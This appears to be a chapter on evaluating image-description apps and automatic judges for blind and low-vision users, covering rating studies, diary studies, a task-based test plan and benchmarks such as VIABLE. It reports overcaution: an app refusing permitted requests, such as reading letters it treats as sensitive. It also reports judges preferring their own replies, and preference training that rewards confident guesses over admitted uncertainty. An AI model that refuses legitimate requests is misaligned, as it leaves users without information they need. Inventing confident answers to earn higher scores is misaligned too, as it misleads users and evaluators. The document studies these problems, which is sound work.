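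### Rating a caption before and after seeing the image

Salisbury and colleagues made such a comparison in 2017 by having people rate captions twice. They used 85 tweets with pictures, on subjects such as news, humor and celebrities. Microsoft's CaptionBot captioned each picture without using the text of the tweet. Online workers, paid five cents per caption, then looked at the picture and the tweet and corrected the caption.

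Other workers read a tweet and one of its captions without the picture. They rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with the statement "I think visually impaired people would find this caption helpful." Then they saw the picture and rated the caption again. The average rating fell from 2.91 to 1.85 for the machine captions but rose from 3.63 to 3.74 for the human-corrected captions.

The drop from the first rating to the second measures how misleading a caption is. The first rating reflects how good the caption seems to someone who has only the words, and the second how good it seems to someone who can check it. A caption that said only "a picture" would get a low rating both times, so the drop would be small. A believable but false caption would get a good rating at first and a poor one once it could be checked.

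Salisbury and colleagues also tested whether a conversation could correct a wrong caption. They paired workers for 255 conversations, three for each tweet. One worker could see the picture. The second saw only the tweet and, in two of the three conversations, either a machine caption or a human-corrected one. The second worker asked questions, then wrote a description of the picture. The task took eight minutes on average.

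In a version without a conversation, workers who could see the picture answered eight fixed questions, such as where the scene was and whether the tweet was meant to be funny. Another worker wrote a description from their answers. The table shows ratings of the captions and descriptions by workers who had not helped write them.

| Text | Before seeing the picture | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
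| Machine caption | 2.91 | 1.85 | −1.06 |
| Human-corrected caption | 3.63 | 3.74 | +0.11 |
| Description from a conversation without a caption | 3.70 | 3.65 | −0.05 |
| Description from a conversation that began with a machine caption | 3.92 | 3.64 | −0.28 |
| Description from a conversation that began with a corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 | +0.02 |
| Description from the eight answers | 3.42 | 4.10 | +0.68 |

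When raters could not see the picture, descriptions from conversations that began with a machine caption ranked first, and those from the eight answers ranked fifth. The two swapped places when raters could see the picture, so an evaluator who relied only on ratings made without it would have chosen one of the worst methods over the best.

The conversations repaired most of the damage from the machine captions, since the final rating was 3.64 instead of 1.85. But the resulting descriptions still misled raters significantly more than those from conversations that began with a corrected caption. Salisbury and colleagues suggest that people who trust a wrong caption don't know what to ask. Someone who believes a picture shows a skateboarder may ask what trick he is doing, but not whether he is on a skateboard.

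The experiment's rules probably made this worse, because the worker who could see the picture had to answer the questions without giving a full description, whereas a friend would probably just say the caption was wrong.

Salisbury and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that having no caption is often better than starting with an incorrect one. Descriptions from conversations with no caption and with a machine caption had almost the same final rating, 3.65 and 3.64. The ratings fell more with the machine caption, but the significant differences they report are relative to human-corrected captions, not to conversations without a caption.

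When a rating falls after the rater sees the picture, the fall doesn't show whether the caption said something false or left something out. An absurd caption starts with a low rating, so its rating can't fall far. The raters also never said what they thought was in the picture, so two people who both gave a caption a 4 may have imagined different scenes.

### Sighted people in the blind role

The raters and the 235 workers in the conversations were presumably almost all sighted. Salisbury and colleagues hid the picture from them to simulate blindness because few blind people could use the largely inaccessible crowdsourcing site. They then repeated the conversations with seven blind or visually impaired people. Each discussed three tweets that had uncorrected machine captions, and a researcher answered their questions.

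Sighted raters gave the seven blind participants' descriptions an average rating of 3.83 before seeing the picture and 3.80 afterward. The descriptions did not differ significantly in quality from the sighted workers' descriptions, and the participants asked no new types of question. The average rating fell by 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the sighted workers' descriptions. The blind participants may have been harder to mislead, or the researcher may have given better answers than the crowdworkers. With only about 21 descriptions, the difference could also be due to chance.

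Other evidence suggests that blind people might be easier to mislead. In Huh and colleagues' study of long answers, BLV participants found incorrect answers more plausible than did sighted participants who could not see the image. If this also applies to captions, the fall of 1.06 underestimates how misleading the machine captions would be for blind readers. The seven participants were also 21 to 33 years old, and most used social media several times a day, so their results provide little evidence about someone who lost their sight at 70.

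Recruiting more blind raters would not solve the main problem, because most of them could not see the picture. Sighted raters can still help an evaluator find the most misleading captions in a large set, but the evaluator then has to test those captions with blind and low-vision people in another way.

### Replacing the second look

A trusted human description can take the place of the picture. The participant first hears the app's description and rates it. They then hear a description by someone who has examined the object, checked by a second person, and rate the app's description again.

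This needs a control, because a good human description can make even a correct app description seem poor. If ratings fall by 1.2 points for wrong app descriptions and by 0.3 for correct ones, the errors account for only about 0.9 points of the fall.

Comprehension questions measure beliefs more directly. The evaluator writes them while looking at the object, before seeing any of the app's output, and asks them after the participant has used the app. "How many milligrams are in each tablet?" is better than "Is it 200 or 800 milligrams?", which reveals the possible answers. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know" so that the evaluator can separate those who hold a false belief from those who know they lack the information.

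Some participants should answer the same questions without the app. If half of them can name the soup from the shape of the tin and its place in the cupboard, the app accounts for fewer of the correct answers.

*Beyond Being Accurate* had ten BLV participants show what they believed about a 3D computer model by copying it in clay. They heard a short description of the model and could ask questions about it. A sighted researcher acted as the AI system, reading answers from prepared scripts. The researcher could not see the clay and so could not correct mistakes. Participants then asked for one change to the model, as if instructing an AI tool.

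The descriptions gave participants a general impression of an object but did not let them specify changes, which requires knowing details they may never have thought to ask about. The researchers distinguish failures of accuracy, completeness, expression and navigation, and argue that accuracy tests alone cannot detect these gaps. A clay copy can also be wrong because the participant is unused to working with clay, so an evaluator should ask the participant about the copy as well as photograph it.

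The researchers also avoided simulating blindness in their pilot study. The first author, who is blind, acted as the user while 12 sighted people described models to him.

### Ratings and correctness in daily use

Diary studies can show how people judge an app in their own kitchens and offices, which laboratory questions don't. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected ratings and judgments of correctness in a two-week diary study. The 20 participants used the app 551 times and completed a survey after 446 of these uses. On average, they rated their satisfaction 4.13 out of 5 and their trust 3.76. They were somewhat or very satisfied with 73% of the rated uses and dissatisfied with 7%.

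The researchers compared the app's replies with the photographs. The table shows the results for the 549 follow-up questions that the photographs could answer.

| Reply | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| True but incomplete | 35 | 6% |
| Partly wrong | 43 | 8% |
| Wrong | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 4% |

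The app answered 468 of these questions, and 122 of its answers (26%) contained something false. For questions about text and graphics, 54 of 118 answers (46%) did.

These error rates can't be compared directly with the ratings, because each rating covered a first description, which was usually right, and sometimes several answers as well. Many of the high ratings were therefore probably deserved. Ratings also reflect large differences in quality. In the research group's earlier study, which used a much less accurate captioning model, average satisfaction was only 2.76.

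Users' comments suggest that their satisfaction depends on how much effort the app takes to use and on the errors they discover. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction rating after the app misread an airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Another reported no problems with the app but complained that using it "just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!"

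An evaluator can use the same kind of diary to test how well ratings follow accuracy, by comparing the average rating for correct outputs with the average for wrong ones. If correct outputs average 4.2 and wrong ones 4.1, the ratings are almost useless for finding errors. Any automatic metric trained on such ratings has the same weakness.

The diary is less useful for measuring harm. The researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which probably reduced how often participants acted on wrong answers. All 20 were also experienced users of description apps. Beginners may trust different answers and check fewer.

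In an American Foundation for the Blind survey, described in the chapter *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* of its March 2026 report *The AI Quagmire*, 56.3% of disabled users rated AI image descriptions as mostly accurate, compared with 46.4% of nondisabled users. Yet blind and low-vision users, who made up most of the disabled group, were more than twice as likely as nondisabled users to report that a mistake had harmed them.

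By contrast, fewer disabled users (50.5%) than nondisabled users (58.5%) rated automatic captions of speech as mostly accurate. The American Foundation for the Blind suggests that disabled people detect errors better in captions than in image descriptions.

That explanation is reasonable for blind people who use image descriptions, but it does not fit the caption users well. In Hanuschock and Silverman's later analysis of the survey, 473 of the 527 disabled caption users had full hearing, so most of them could check the captions by ear, just as nondisabled users could. They may have rated captions lower because they relied on them more or used them for more difficult speech. Separate accuracy ratings for blind, deaf and other disabled users would help settle this, but they would still measure only how accurate people believe the output to be.

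One respondent used an AI tool to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The tool gave wrong information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the respondent checked it with a person first. An evaluator has to count the check itself. A satisfaction score would not show how much work it involved, and neither would a count of wrong tax returns, because the check prevented the mistakes.

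### Answers that are correct but too long

An app can give a correct answer and still waste the user's time. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. The original paper appears to be *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same app at the same university.

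Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues worked with 11 blind people, four of them totally blind. Participants first tried five staged tasks in a laboratory, where they learned ways to control the app's answers, such as asking for less detail or telling it that they only wanted to find the soup box. They then used Be My AI at home for 10 days and discussed the results in an interview.

The study collected 418 interactions. Half of the conversations took three turns or more, and one took 21. The app's replies were typically about ten times as long as what the user typed or said. At 200 words a minute, a 150-word reply to a 15-word question takes 45 seconds to hear. Three such replies take more than two minutes, even if the answer is only "the box on the left".

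Participants wanted to switch between short and detailed answers depending on how much time they had. They also wanted directions relative to their own position rather than to the edges of the photograph, help with aiming the camera, and ways to verify answers when the stakes were high. An accuracy score would reflect none of these needs, but most of them affect how long a task takes.

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that most interactions succeeded. When a diary entry left the outcome unclear, they asked the participant to confirm or correct their interpretation. Participants know whether they found the soup box, but may not know whether the app read its expiration date correctly. Evaluators counting successes should therefore check the object or the photograph as well as ask the user.

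### Counting completed tasks

Some tasks have a result that anyone can check, such as whether a person has reached a door or assembled a shelf. Assembly suits this kind of test because a misplaced part is still there when the person finishes. In *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied blind people's experiences with assembling, operating and troubleshooting products, using both ordinary manuals and AI-rewritten instructions.

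Navigation tests have also produced clear results. *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions* (Azania, 2026) reports the early tests of Mobilio that Harvard SEAS announced in August 2026. People who used the app with a cane reached their destinations up to 13% faster and had 41% fewer collisions indoors than people who used Google Maps with a cane.

These measures are much closer to what users care about than a detector's average precision. But the results depend on what the app is compared with. Google Maps gives directions and doesn't warn about obstacles, so the test can't show whether Mobilio prevents more collisions than another obstacle detector would. How much "41% fewer" matters also depends on the starting number. A drop from 10 collisions per walk to about six matters more than a drop from one every 10 walks to one every 17.

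### A plan for testing one app

Suppose an evaluator chooses five tasks to test a new app that answers questions about packages and mail. In each task, a person's actions show what they believe.

| Task | Ground truth | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Put soups that contain milk in a separate box | Ingredient lists | Leaving a soup with milk among the others |
| Set a timer for a frozen meal | Cooking time on the package | Setting a different time |
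| Sort empty medicine boxes by dose | Printed doses | Putting a box in the wrong group |
| Enter the amount due on a made-up bill | The bill | Entering another amount |
| Set aside food that is out of date or has no date | Dates on the packages | Keeping a package that has no date |

The last task tests whether the app gives a date when there is none. The evaluator prepares four versions of each task with different products, for a total of 20 trials.

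**Participants.** The evaluator recruits 24 blind or low-vision people. At least half have no useful sight, and some have never used a description app.

**Comparison.** Each participant does 10 trials with the new app and 10 with whatever they normally use, which may include calling a sighted volunteer. Half the participants start with the new app. The evaluator varies which products are paired with which tool, so that neither tool gets the easier ones. If the new app makes too few errors to study in one session, the evaluator can plant some using the protocol described earlier.

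The evaluator records correct completions, wrong actions and unfinished tasks separately. Someone who sets a package aside because they can't read it has left the task unfinished but has not acted on a false belief.

Task time runs from when the participant picks up the object until they finish or give up, with a limit of five minutes. It includes retaking photographs, listening and checking. Unfinished trials stay in the average, because leaving them out would favor a tool that people often abandon.

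**Extra checks.** The evaluator records each check the user makes and its type. Interviews by Alharbi and colleagues provide a starting list of types, such as feeling the package, opening a second app or asking someone. The evaluator should total checks of right and wrong answers separately, because fewer checks are an improvement if the answers were right but a bad sign if they were wrong.

**Confidence when wrong.** After each trial, and before any feedback, participants rate how sure they are that their action was correct, from 0% to 100%. The evaluator averages these ratings separately for correct and wrong actions.

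The table shows invented results for 240 trials with each set of tools.

| | New app | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 198 | 186 |
| Wrong actions | 22 | 10 |
| Unfinished tasks | 20 | 44 |
| Average time | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Trials with an extra check | 48 | 120 |
| Confidence after correct actions | 91% | 90% |
| Confidence after wrong actions | 88% | 60% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.5 | 3.9 |

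The new app is faster and more popular than people's usual tools, and they complete more tasks with it. But they take more than twice as many wrong actions, and are almost as confident in these as in their correct ones. With their usual tools, they are much less sure when they are wrong, so they would be more likely to check again before doing anything serious.

To decide between the two, the evaluator needs the cost of a wrong action. If a correct completion is worth 1, a wrong action costs c, and an unfinished task counts as zero, the new app is better when

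198 − 22c > 186 − 10c

which means that c must be below 1. The new app also saves 35 seconds per trial, or 140 minutes over 240 trials. This is about 12 minutes for each additional wrong action. Many people would accept that exchange for ordinary soup, and few would for medicine. The evaluator should therefore report the results for each task and not only the totals.

The difference in wrong actions is 12 out of 240, or 5 percentage points. If the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across the 24 people, the standard error is 15 / √24 ≈ 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. The study would then suggest that the new app causes more wrong actions, but chance could still explain the result.

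After the session, participants can use the app at home for two weeks. They record what they want to know before taking each photograph and what they did afterward. A sighted reviewer checks the photographs each day and promptly calls participants about any dangerous error. The evaluator should still ask participants not to rely on the app alone for medicines, and can therefore measure wrong medicine choices only in the laboratory, using empty boxes.

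### Letting users decide which risks to take

The app may have refused to help in some of the 20 unfinished tasks in the invented results. Developers often treat a refusal as the safe result, but the user still needs the information, and what happens next depends on what other ways they have to get it.

Suppose 100 people ask an app to read a medicine label, and it would get the dose wrong for three of them without their noticing. The developer makes the app refuse all such requests. Sixty of them then ask sighted people, who misread 0.5% of labels. Twenty-five rely on memory or the feel of the package and are wrong 10% of the time. The other 15 go without the medicine.

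| | App answers | App refuses |
|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong dose | 3 | 60 × 0.005 + 25 × 0.10 = 2.8 |
| People who go without | 0 | 15 |

Refusing prevents almost no wrong doses and leaves 15 people without their medicine. If everyone had a reliable person to ask, refusing would reduce wrong doses from 3 to 0.5 and leave nobody without medicine. An evaluator can find out which case is more realistic by including refusals in the test and recording what participants do next.

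Some refusals have little to do with accuracy. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, the app declined 28 questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It was inconsistent, refusing to tell one participant about eye color but describing other participants' appearance, and it read out a letter with one participant's salary but declined to read names or addresses for others. But when text was unreadable, it tended to answer confidently.

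These refusals can reduce blind users' privacy instead of protecting it. A person whose app won't read a letter about their salary may have to show it to a neighbor. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call such safety decisions artificial barriers to information. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers get the user's consent before censoring descriptions.

There is a good case for letting users decide, because they know how serious a mistake would be, whether they can check the answer, and whom they would otherwise have to ask. A developer who sets one rule for everyone can't take these circumstances into account. Sighted people make similar decisions when they read a label in poor light without their glasses.

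The main objection is that people can't sensibly accept a risk they don't know about. Users who rarely discover errors will tend to think errors are rare. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend giving users realistic expectations so that they don't rely too much on AI for medical information or safe travel. The decision to accept the risk may also affect other people, for example when a parent reads the dose on a child's medicine.

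Giving users a choice also does not justify inventing an answer. If the dose is outside the photograph, the app has no information about it, and the user gains nothing by accepting a guess. Letting the user decide makes sense when the app has a probable reading and can truthfully say how often such readings are wrong.

An evaluator can test whether users know enough to decide if the app should answer uncertain questions about medicines. Participants make that decision and estimate how many of 100 such answers would be wrong. If they guess one and the true number is 15, the app has not given them enough information to decide.

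## Scoring many outputs with automatic judges

The plan for testing one app on packages and mail needs 24 participants and two weeks of home use, which is too much to repeat for every version of a model. Many evaluators therefore use an automatic judge, a model that grades another model's output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *VIABLE* that a judge running on their own hardware takes about 13.5 seconds per reply, or under four hours for 1,000 replies.

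### How a judge works

The judge receives the photograph or video frames, the user's question and the reply. The evaluator's instructions define an error and the form of the grade. The judge may give a score from 1 to 5, choose the better of two replies, or list the errors it finds. A list is most useful for apps that blind and low-vision people rely on, because a 3 out of 5 could mean either a wrong dose or a clumsy sentence.

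Some judges are more lenient than others. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) compared the scores that Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models gave to the same audio descriptions of videos. Scores from different judges correlated at only 0.38 to 0.74. An evaluator should therefore use one judge for every system in a comparison, and regrade the old outputs after switching judges.

Before relying on a judge, the evaluator compares its grades with people's grades on a sample. Overall agreement can be high even for a judge that approves everything, so the evaluator needs the same two rates as for users: the share of wrong replies the judge flags and the share of correct replies it flags.

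### Twelve kinds of failure

VIABLE tests whether judges can find errors in replies to blind and low-vision users. Zhao and colleagues began with 10,595 questions about video clips of outdoor walks (2,014 questions), indoor scenes (5,376) and hands handling objects (3,205), each with a reference answer. From these they built 312,365 judging tasks. In 222,073 of them, the judge has to diagnose one or two failures that Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced into a reference answer. The other tasks test for bias and consistency.

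The scheme has 12 types of failure. Suppose a user photographs a blue box of ibuprofen and asks, "What is this, and how many can I take?" The tablets are 400 mg, but the strength is too blurred to read in the photo. A warning not to take them with other painkillers is legible. The app replies, "This red box contains 200 mg ibuprofen tablets. You can take two now. See the back of the box for more information." The table shows the grades for this reply.

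| Code and failure | What it covers | In the sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| P1 Wrong object or attribute | Wrong object, number, color or state | Yes, the box is blue |
| P2 Wrong position | Wrong place or direction | No |
| P3 Misread text or detail | Misread print, or a missed small detail | Yes, the strength is 400 mg |
| P4 Omitted evidence | Important visible information left out | Yes, the warning is missing |
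| C1 Wrong steps | Steps missing or out of order | No |
| C2 Unjustified inference | A guess presented as fact | Yes, nobody could read "200 mg" in this photograph |
| C3 Contradiction | Two statements that conflict | No |
| A1 Unsafe advice | Risky advice, or no warning where one is necessary | Yes, two tablets would be 800 mg, twice what the reply implies |
| A2 Unusable guidance | Nothing the user can act on | Yes, a blind user can't read the back |
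| A3 Failure to ask | A definite answer when the image is unclear | Yes, the app should have asked for another photograph |
| I1 Padding | Irrelevant or repeated content | No |
| I2 Cut-off reply | An ending before the main information | No |

The reply has seven failures, but VIABLE's instructions allow a judge to report only two, with the most severe first. A reasonable grade is A1, then A3. If the developer corrected the color and added the warning about painkillers, the grade could stay the same. An evaluator who wants to track improvements should let the judge list every failure.

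The types also overlap. The words "200 mg" count as a misreading, an unjustified inference and a failure to ask for a better photograph. If the researchers had inserted them as a misreading (P3) and a judge answered "A1, A3", its diagnosis would be marked wrong even though it had found the dangerous part of the reply.

### How well the judges found the failures

The table shows results for the seven judges. In the first column, a judge succeeded if either of its two codes matched the single inserted failure. For the third column, each judge compared a correct answer with an altered one twice, with the order reversed the second time.

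| Judge | Named the single failure | Named both of two failures | Chose the correct answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 27.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 3.4% | 34.9% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1% | 2.8% | 34.8% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6% | 2.4% | 32.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 22.7% |

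Picking two of the 12 codes at random would name the single failure 17% of the time, so the small open models did little better than guessing. GPT-5.4's 52.6% probably understates how often it noticed that something was wrong, because the failure types overlap. In the comparison test, which doesn't depend on the codes, GPT-5.4 still failed to choose the correct answer consistently in about a third of cases.

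As judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had particular trouble detecting omitted evidence, contradictions and failures to ask for clarification. This is a serious weakness for BLV users, who rated missing information as the most frequent error in Garg and colleagues' survey. A developer who relied on these judges could make omissions and guesses more common without seeing the score fall much.

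Every diagnosis task in VIABLE contains a failure, so the results don't show how often a judge would flag a correct reply. Two members of the research team checked 200 altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them, so in a few cases no judge could have found it. Zhao and colleagues note that natural errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Newer models have replaced the two strongest judges and would probably do better.

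The judges also showed biases. MiniCPM chose a padded answer over a shorter one with the same meaning in 80.3% of pairs, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 chose its own reply over the reference answer 94.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this self-preference, though some of its replies may have been better than the reference answers. Including replies from other models would have helped separate the two explanations. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in all three runs of a task only 65.9% of the time, so an evaluator should run a judge more than once.

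Training Qwen3-VL on 10,000 examples barely changed its results. It helped more to give the judge measurements from software that detects objects and estimates distance, and to have it check one group of failures at a time. This slower method raised GPT-5.4's success with single failures by 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the type of video. Grading took 64 to 124 seconds per reply, or 18 to 34 hours for 1,000 replies.

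### A metric based on eight people

VIABLE's judges look for errors. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead wanted a metric to predict which descriptions BLV people like. They recruited eight BLV people in South Korea. Six took part in the first round, and two of those six joined the other two in the second. Seven of the eight were between 48 and 55 years old, and seven were men.

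Five small open models wrote the descriptions, and GPT-4o mini revised them. In the first round, an interviewer explained a scene and a request, such as entering a particular shop. The participant then compared an open model's description with GPT-4o mini's version. They rated both for overall quality and on whether each reduced their fear, gave enough information, was concise, and included anything they couldn't act on.

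Participants mostly preferred the open models. Several disliked general warnings such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which were common in GPT-4o mini's descriptions. But pairs of participants who received the same questions agreed only 22% to 41% of the time. The researchers then used the feedback to rewrite the descriptions in a fixed format. One participant preferred the new version in 92% of comparisons, and two others in only 29%.

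An and colleagues next tested whether existing metrics matched the ratings. They used Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CLIPScore's correlation with the overall ratings was −0.02. The best existing metric, BLIP-S, which also compares an image with a text, reached 0.10, so it ordered about 55% of pairs the way the participants did. Its correlation with a standard set of sighted people's ratings was 0.57.

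The researchers then trained BLIP-S further to create their own metric, Eye4B-S. They could not collect enough BLV ratings for this, so they used about 11,200 pairs of texts and treated the open model's text as better in every pair, because six people had preferred it on average. Eye4B-S therefore learned to distinguish that model's writing from that of three others.

| Metric | Correlation with overall ratings | Correlation with the average of the other four ratings |
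|---|---|---|
| BLIP-S | 0.1008 | 0.1548 |
| Eye4B-S | 0.1028 | 0.1525 |

The data do not support An and colleagues' conclusion that Eye4B-S matches BLV preferences better than existing metrics. One correlation rose by 0.002 and the other fell slightly. With a sample of 98, a correlation must be about 0.13 to be distinguishable from zero, so a gain of 0.002 has no practical meaning.

The interviews are more useful than the metric. Eight people are enough to discover that generic warnings annoy some users, or that some want an overview before the details. A developer can turn these findings into options in the app and test them with more people. But a score based on so few people can't reliably rank systems for BLV users in general, especially when the eight disagree this much.

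### Preference, truth and safety

An and colleagues' ratings also contain little information about accuracy. The researchers left out dark and very blurry photographs. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences* (2025), they also discarded low-quality descriptions before the interviews because even GPT-4o mini often invented objects or gave wrong directions. Participants therefore mostly chose between descriptions that sighted people had already approved.

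Users may prefer a reply that is false, and even a true reply may be unsafe. The table gives three hypothetical replies to the question about the ibuprofen box.

| Reply | Would users like it? | Is it true? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen, 200 mg. You can take two." | Probably, it is short and answers the question | No | No |
| "It's ibuprofen." | Less, it ignores half the question | Yes | No, it leaves out the warning |
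| "Ibuprofen, in a red box. Don't combine it with other painkillers. I can't read the strength, so please take another photograph." | Perhaps, though it asks for more work | No, the box is blue | Yes |

BLV people are the authority on what they prefer, including how long a description should be. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) collected 1,600 judgments from four BLV raters on descriptions of lecture slides. The raters did not always prefer descriptions that followed professional accessibility rules, particularly rules about length. But someone who can't see the photograph can't establish whether a description is true, so the evaluator needs the ground truth to judge accuracy. Judging safety also requires knowing what the user will do with the answer, as in the task-based tests described earlier.

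The difficulty appears in part of An and colleagues' second round, in which four participants compared accurate descriptions by people with model descriptions that nobody had checked for invented details. They preferred the human ones in seven of 12 comparisons (58%). VIABLE's small pilot study has a similar limit. In 67.5% of 40 comparisons, two BLV participants preferred the replies revised with the improved judge's help, but the researchers did not ask them to verify anything in the videos.

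### How a judge can reward fluent errors

Developers often train a judge on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. Eye4B-S used a common formula for this, in which s₁ is the judge's score for the preferred reply and s₂ its score for the other:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))]

Training lowers the judge's average loss by giving preferred replies higher scores. Suppose BLV raters compare a confident but wrong dose with an honest statement that the label is unreadable, and 70% choose the confident reply because they cannot tell it is wrong. The loss is lowest when the judge scores the confident reply higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The formula does not include the real dose. If the developer then trains the app to earn high scores, the app will learn to guess when it cannot read a label.

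The 70% figure is invented, but Huh and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty made answers seem less correct to BLV participants. Preference can also conflict with safety. Eye4B-S always treated GPT-4o mini's text as worse, so it could learn to penalize warnings in general, including those a user needs.

Judges can favor fluent errors even without such training. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the name of a park. One reply correctly stated that the name was not visible, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was on a bench. The judge chose the reply with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly that the name was not visible when the researchers asked it directly.

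Across the main judges Zou and colleagues tested, accuracy was 41 to 59 percentage points lower when the more informative reply was the wrong one. Removing the image lowered accuracy by less than five points, so the judges were mostly grading the text. As a remedy, the researchers had the judge correct both replies against the image and then compare them with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

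An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by keeping the three targets separate. The judge first checks each reply for false statements and dangerous omissions. The evaluator then uses BLV people's preferences to choose only among the replies that pass.

### Validating a judge

To test a judge, the evaluator can use photographs taken by BLV people, with the ground truth recorded from the objects. The evaluator writes a correct reply for each photograph, then a second reply for the same photograph with one detail changed, such as 400 mg to 200 mg.

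*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used this kind of test on charts and other standard images. On average, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored the correct text above the altered text 87% of the time, GPT-4o 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. A judge that ignored the image would reach at most 50%. Results also depended heavily on the material. Llama-3.2-Vision found every error in a set of 22 science questions but averaged 48% over four sets.

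The altered copy must be as fluent as the original, because a test with clumsy errors would make a judge look better than it is. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that judges recognized more than 80% of replies that contained both a visual error and bad reasoning. When only the visual detail was wrong, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points.

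The evaluator should report the results separately for each type of failure. A judge that finds 95 of 100 wrong objects and 35 of 100 wrong doses averages 65%, which is far from its rate on either type. Psychias and Gao's judge, GPT-5.5, found over 85% of the rule violations in five categories, but only 62% of descriptions that repeated what the lecturer had already said. With 100 planted errors of each type, a result near 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

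These results also let the evaluator correct the judge's totals. Let f be the share of all replies that the judge flags, s the share of wrong replies it flags, and u the share of correct replies it flags. The estimated error rate is

e = (f − u) / (s − u)

Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of an app's replies, with s = 80% and u = 5%. The error rate is then 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%. After an update, the judge flags only 8.5%. If the new errors are more plausible and s has fallen to 40%, the error rate is still 0.035 / 0.35 = 10%. As with d, the evaluator has to measure s again after a major update.

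BLV people should also take part regularly, for example twice a year and after every major update. They can rate a sample of replies for length and usefulness and go through the planted errors to show which ones they notice. The evaluator should compare the judge with each person separately. Psychias and Gao did this because a metric that matches BLV preferences should do better than chance for every rater, and an average can hide a rater whose preferences the metric gets wrong.

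### When the judge makes the same mistake

If glare makes the 4 in "400 mg" look like a 2, the app may read "200 mg", and the judge may make the same mistake and approve the reading. An evaluator who uses one model to judge another needs to know how often this happens.

Models have trouble with many of the same images. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. For six open models, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within a model family and 0.37 between families. A judge from another family should therefore help, but only partly.

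Studies of text tasks also found shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on a standard set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models shared more errors. A panel of judges is therefore less reliable than its size suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

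n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

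Judges can also fail to prefer the correct reply even when they read the image correctly. Park and colleagues separated these errors from misreadings by also asking each judge directly about the visual detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of pairs. In 14.0% of pairs it also got the direct question wrong, but in 16.4% it answered the question correctly and still failed to prefer the correct reply. An evaluator can reduce the second kind of error by having the judge read the label before it receives the app's reply.

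None of these studies measured how often a judge accepts an app's own misreadings of BLV people's photographs. An evaluator can measure this by collecting the app's wrong replies and giving them to judges from the app's model family and from other families. For a fixed test set, giving the judge the ground truth along with the image is safer. The judge then only has to compare "200 mg" in the reply with "400 mg" in the record, so glare in the photograph no longer matters. It still needs the image to check details that nobody recorded, such as the color of the box.
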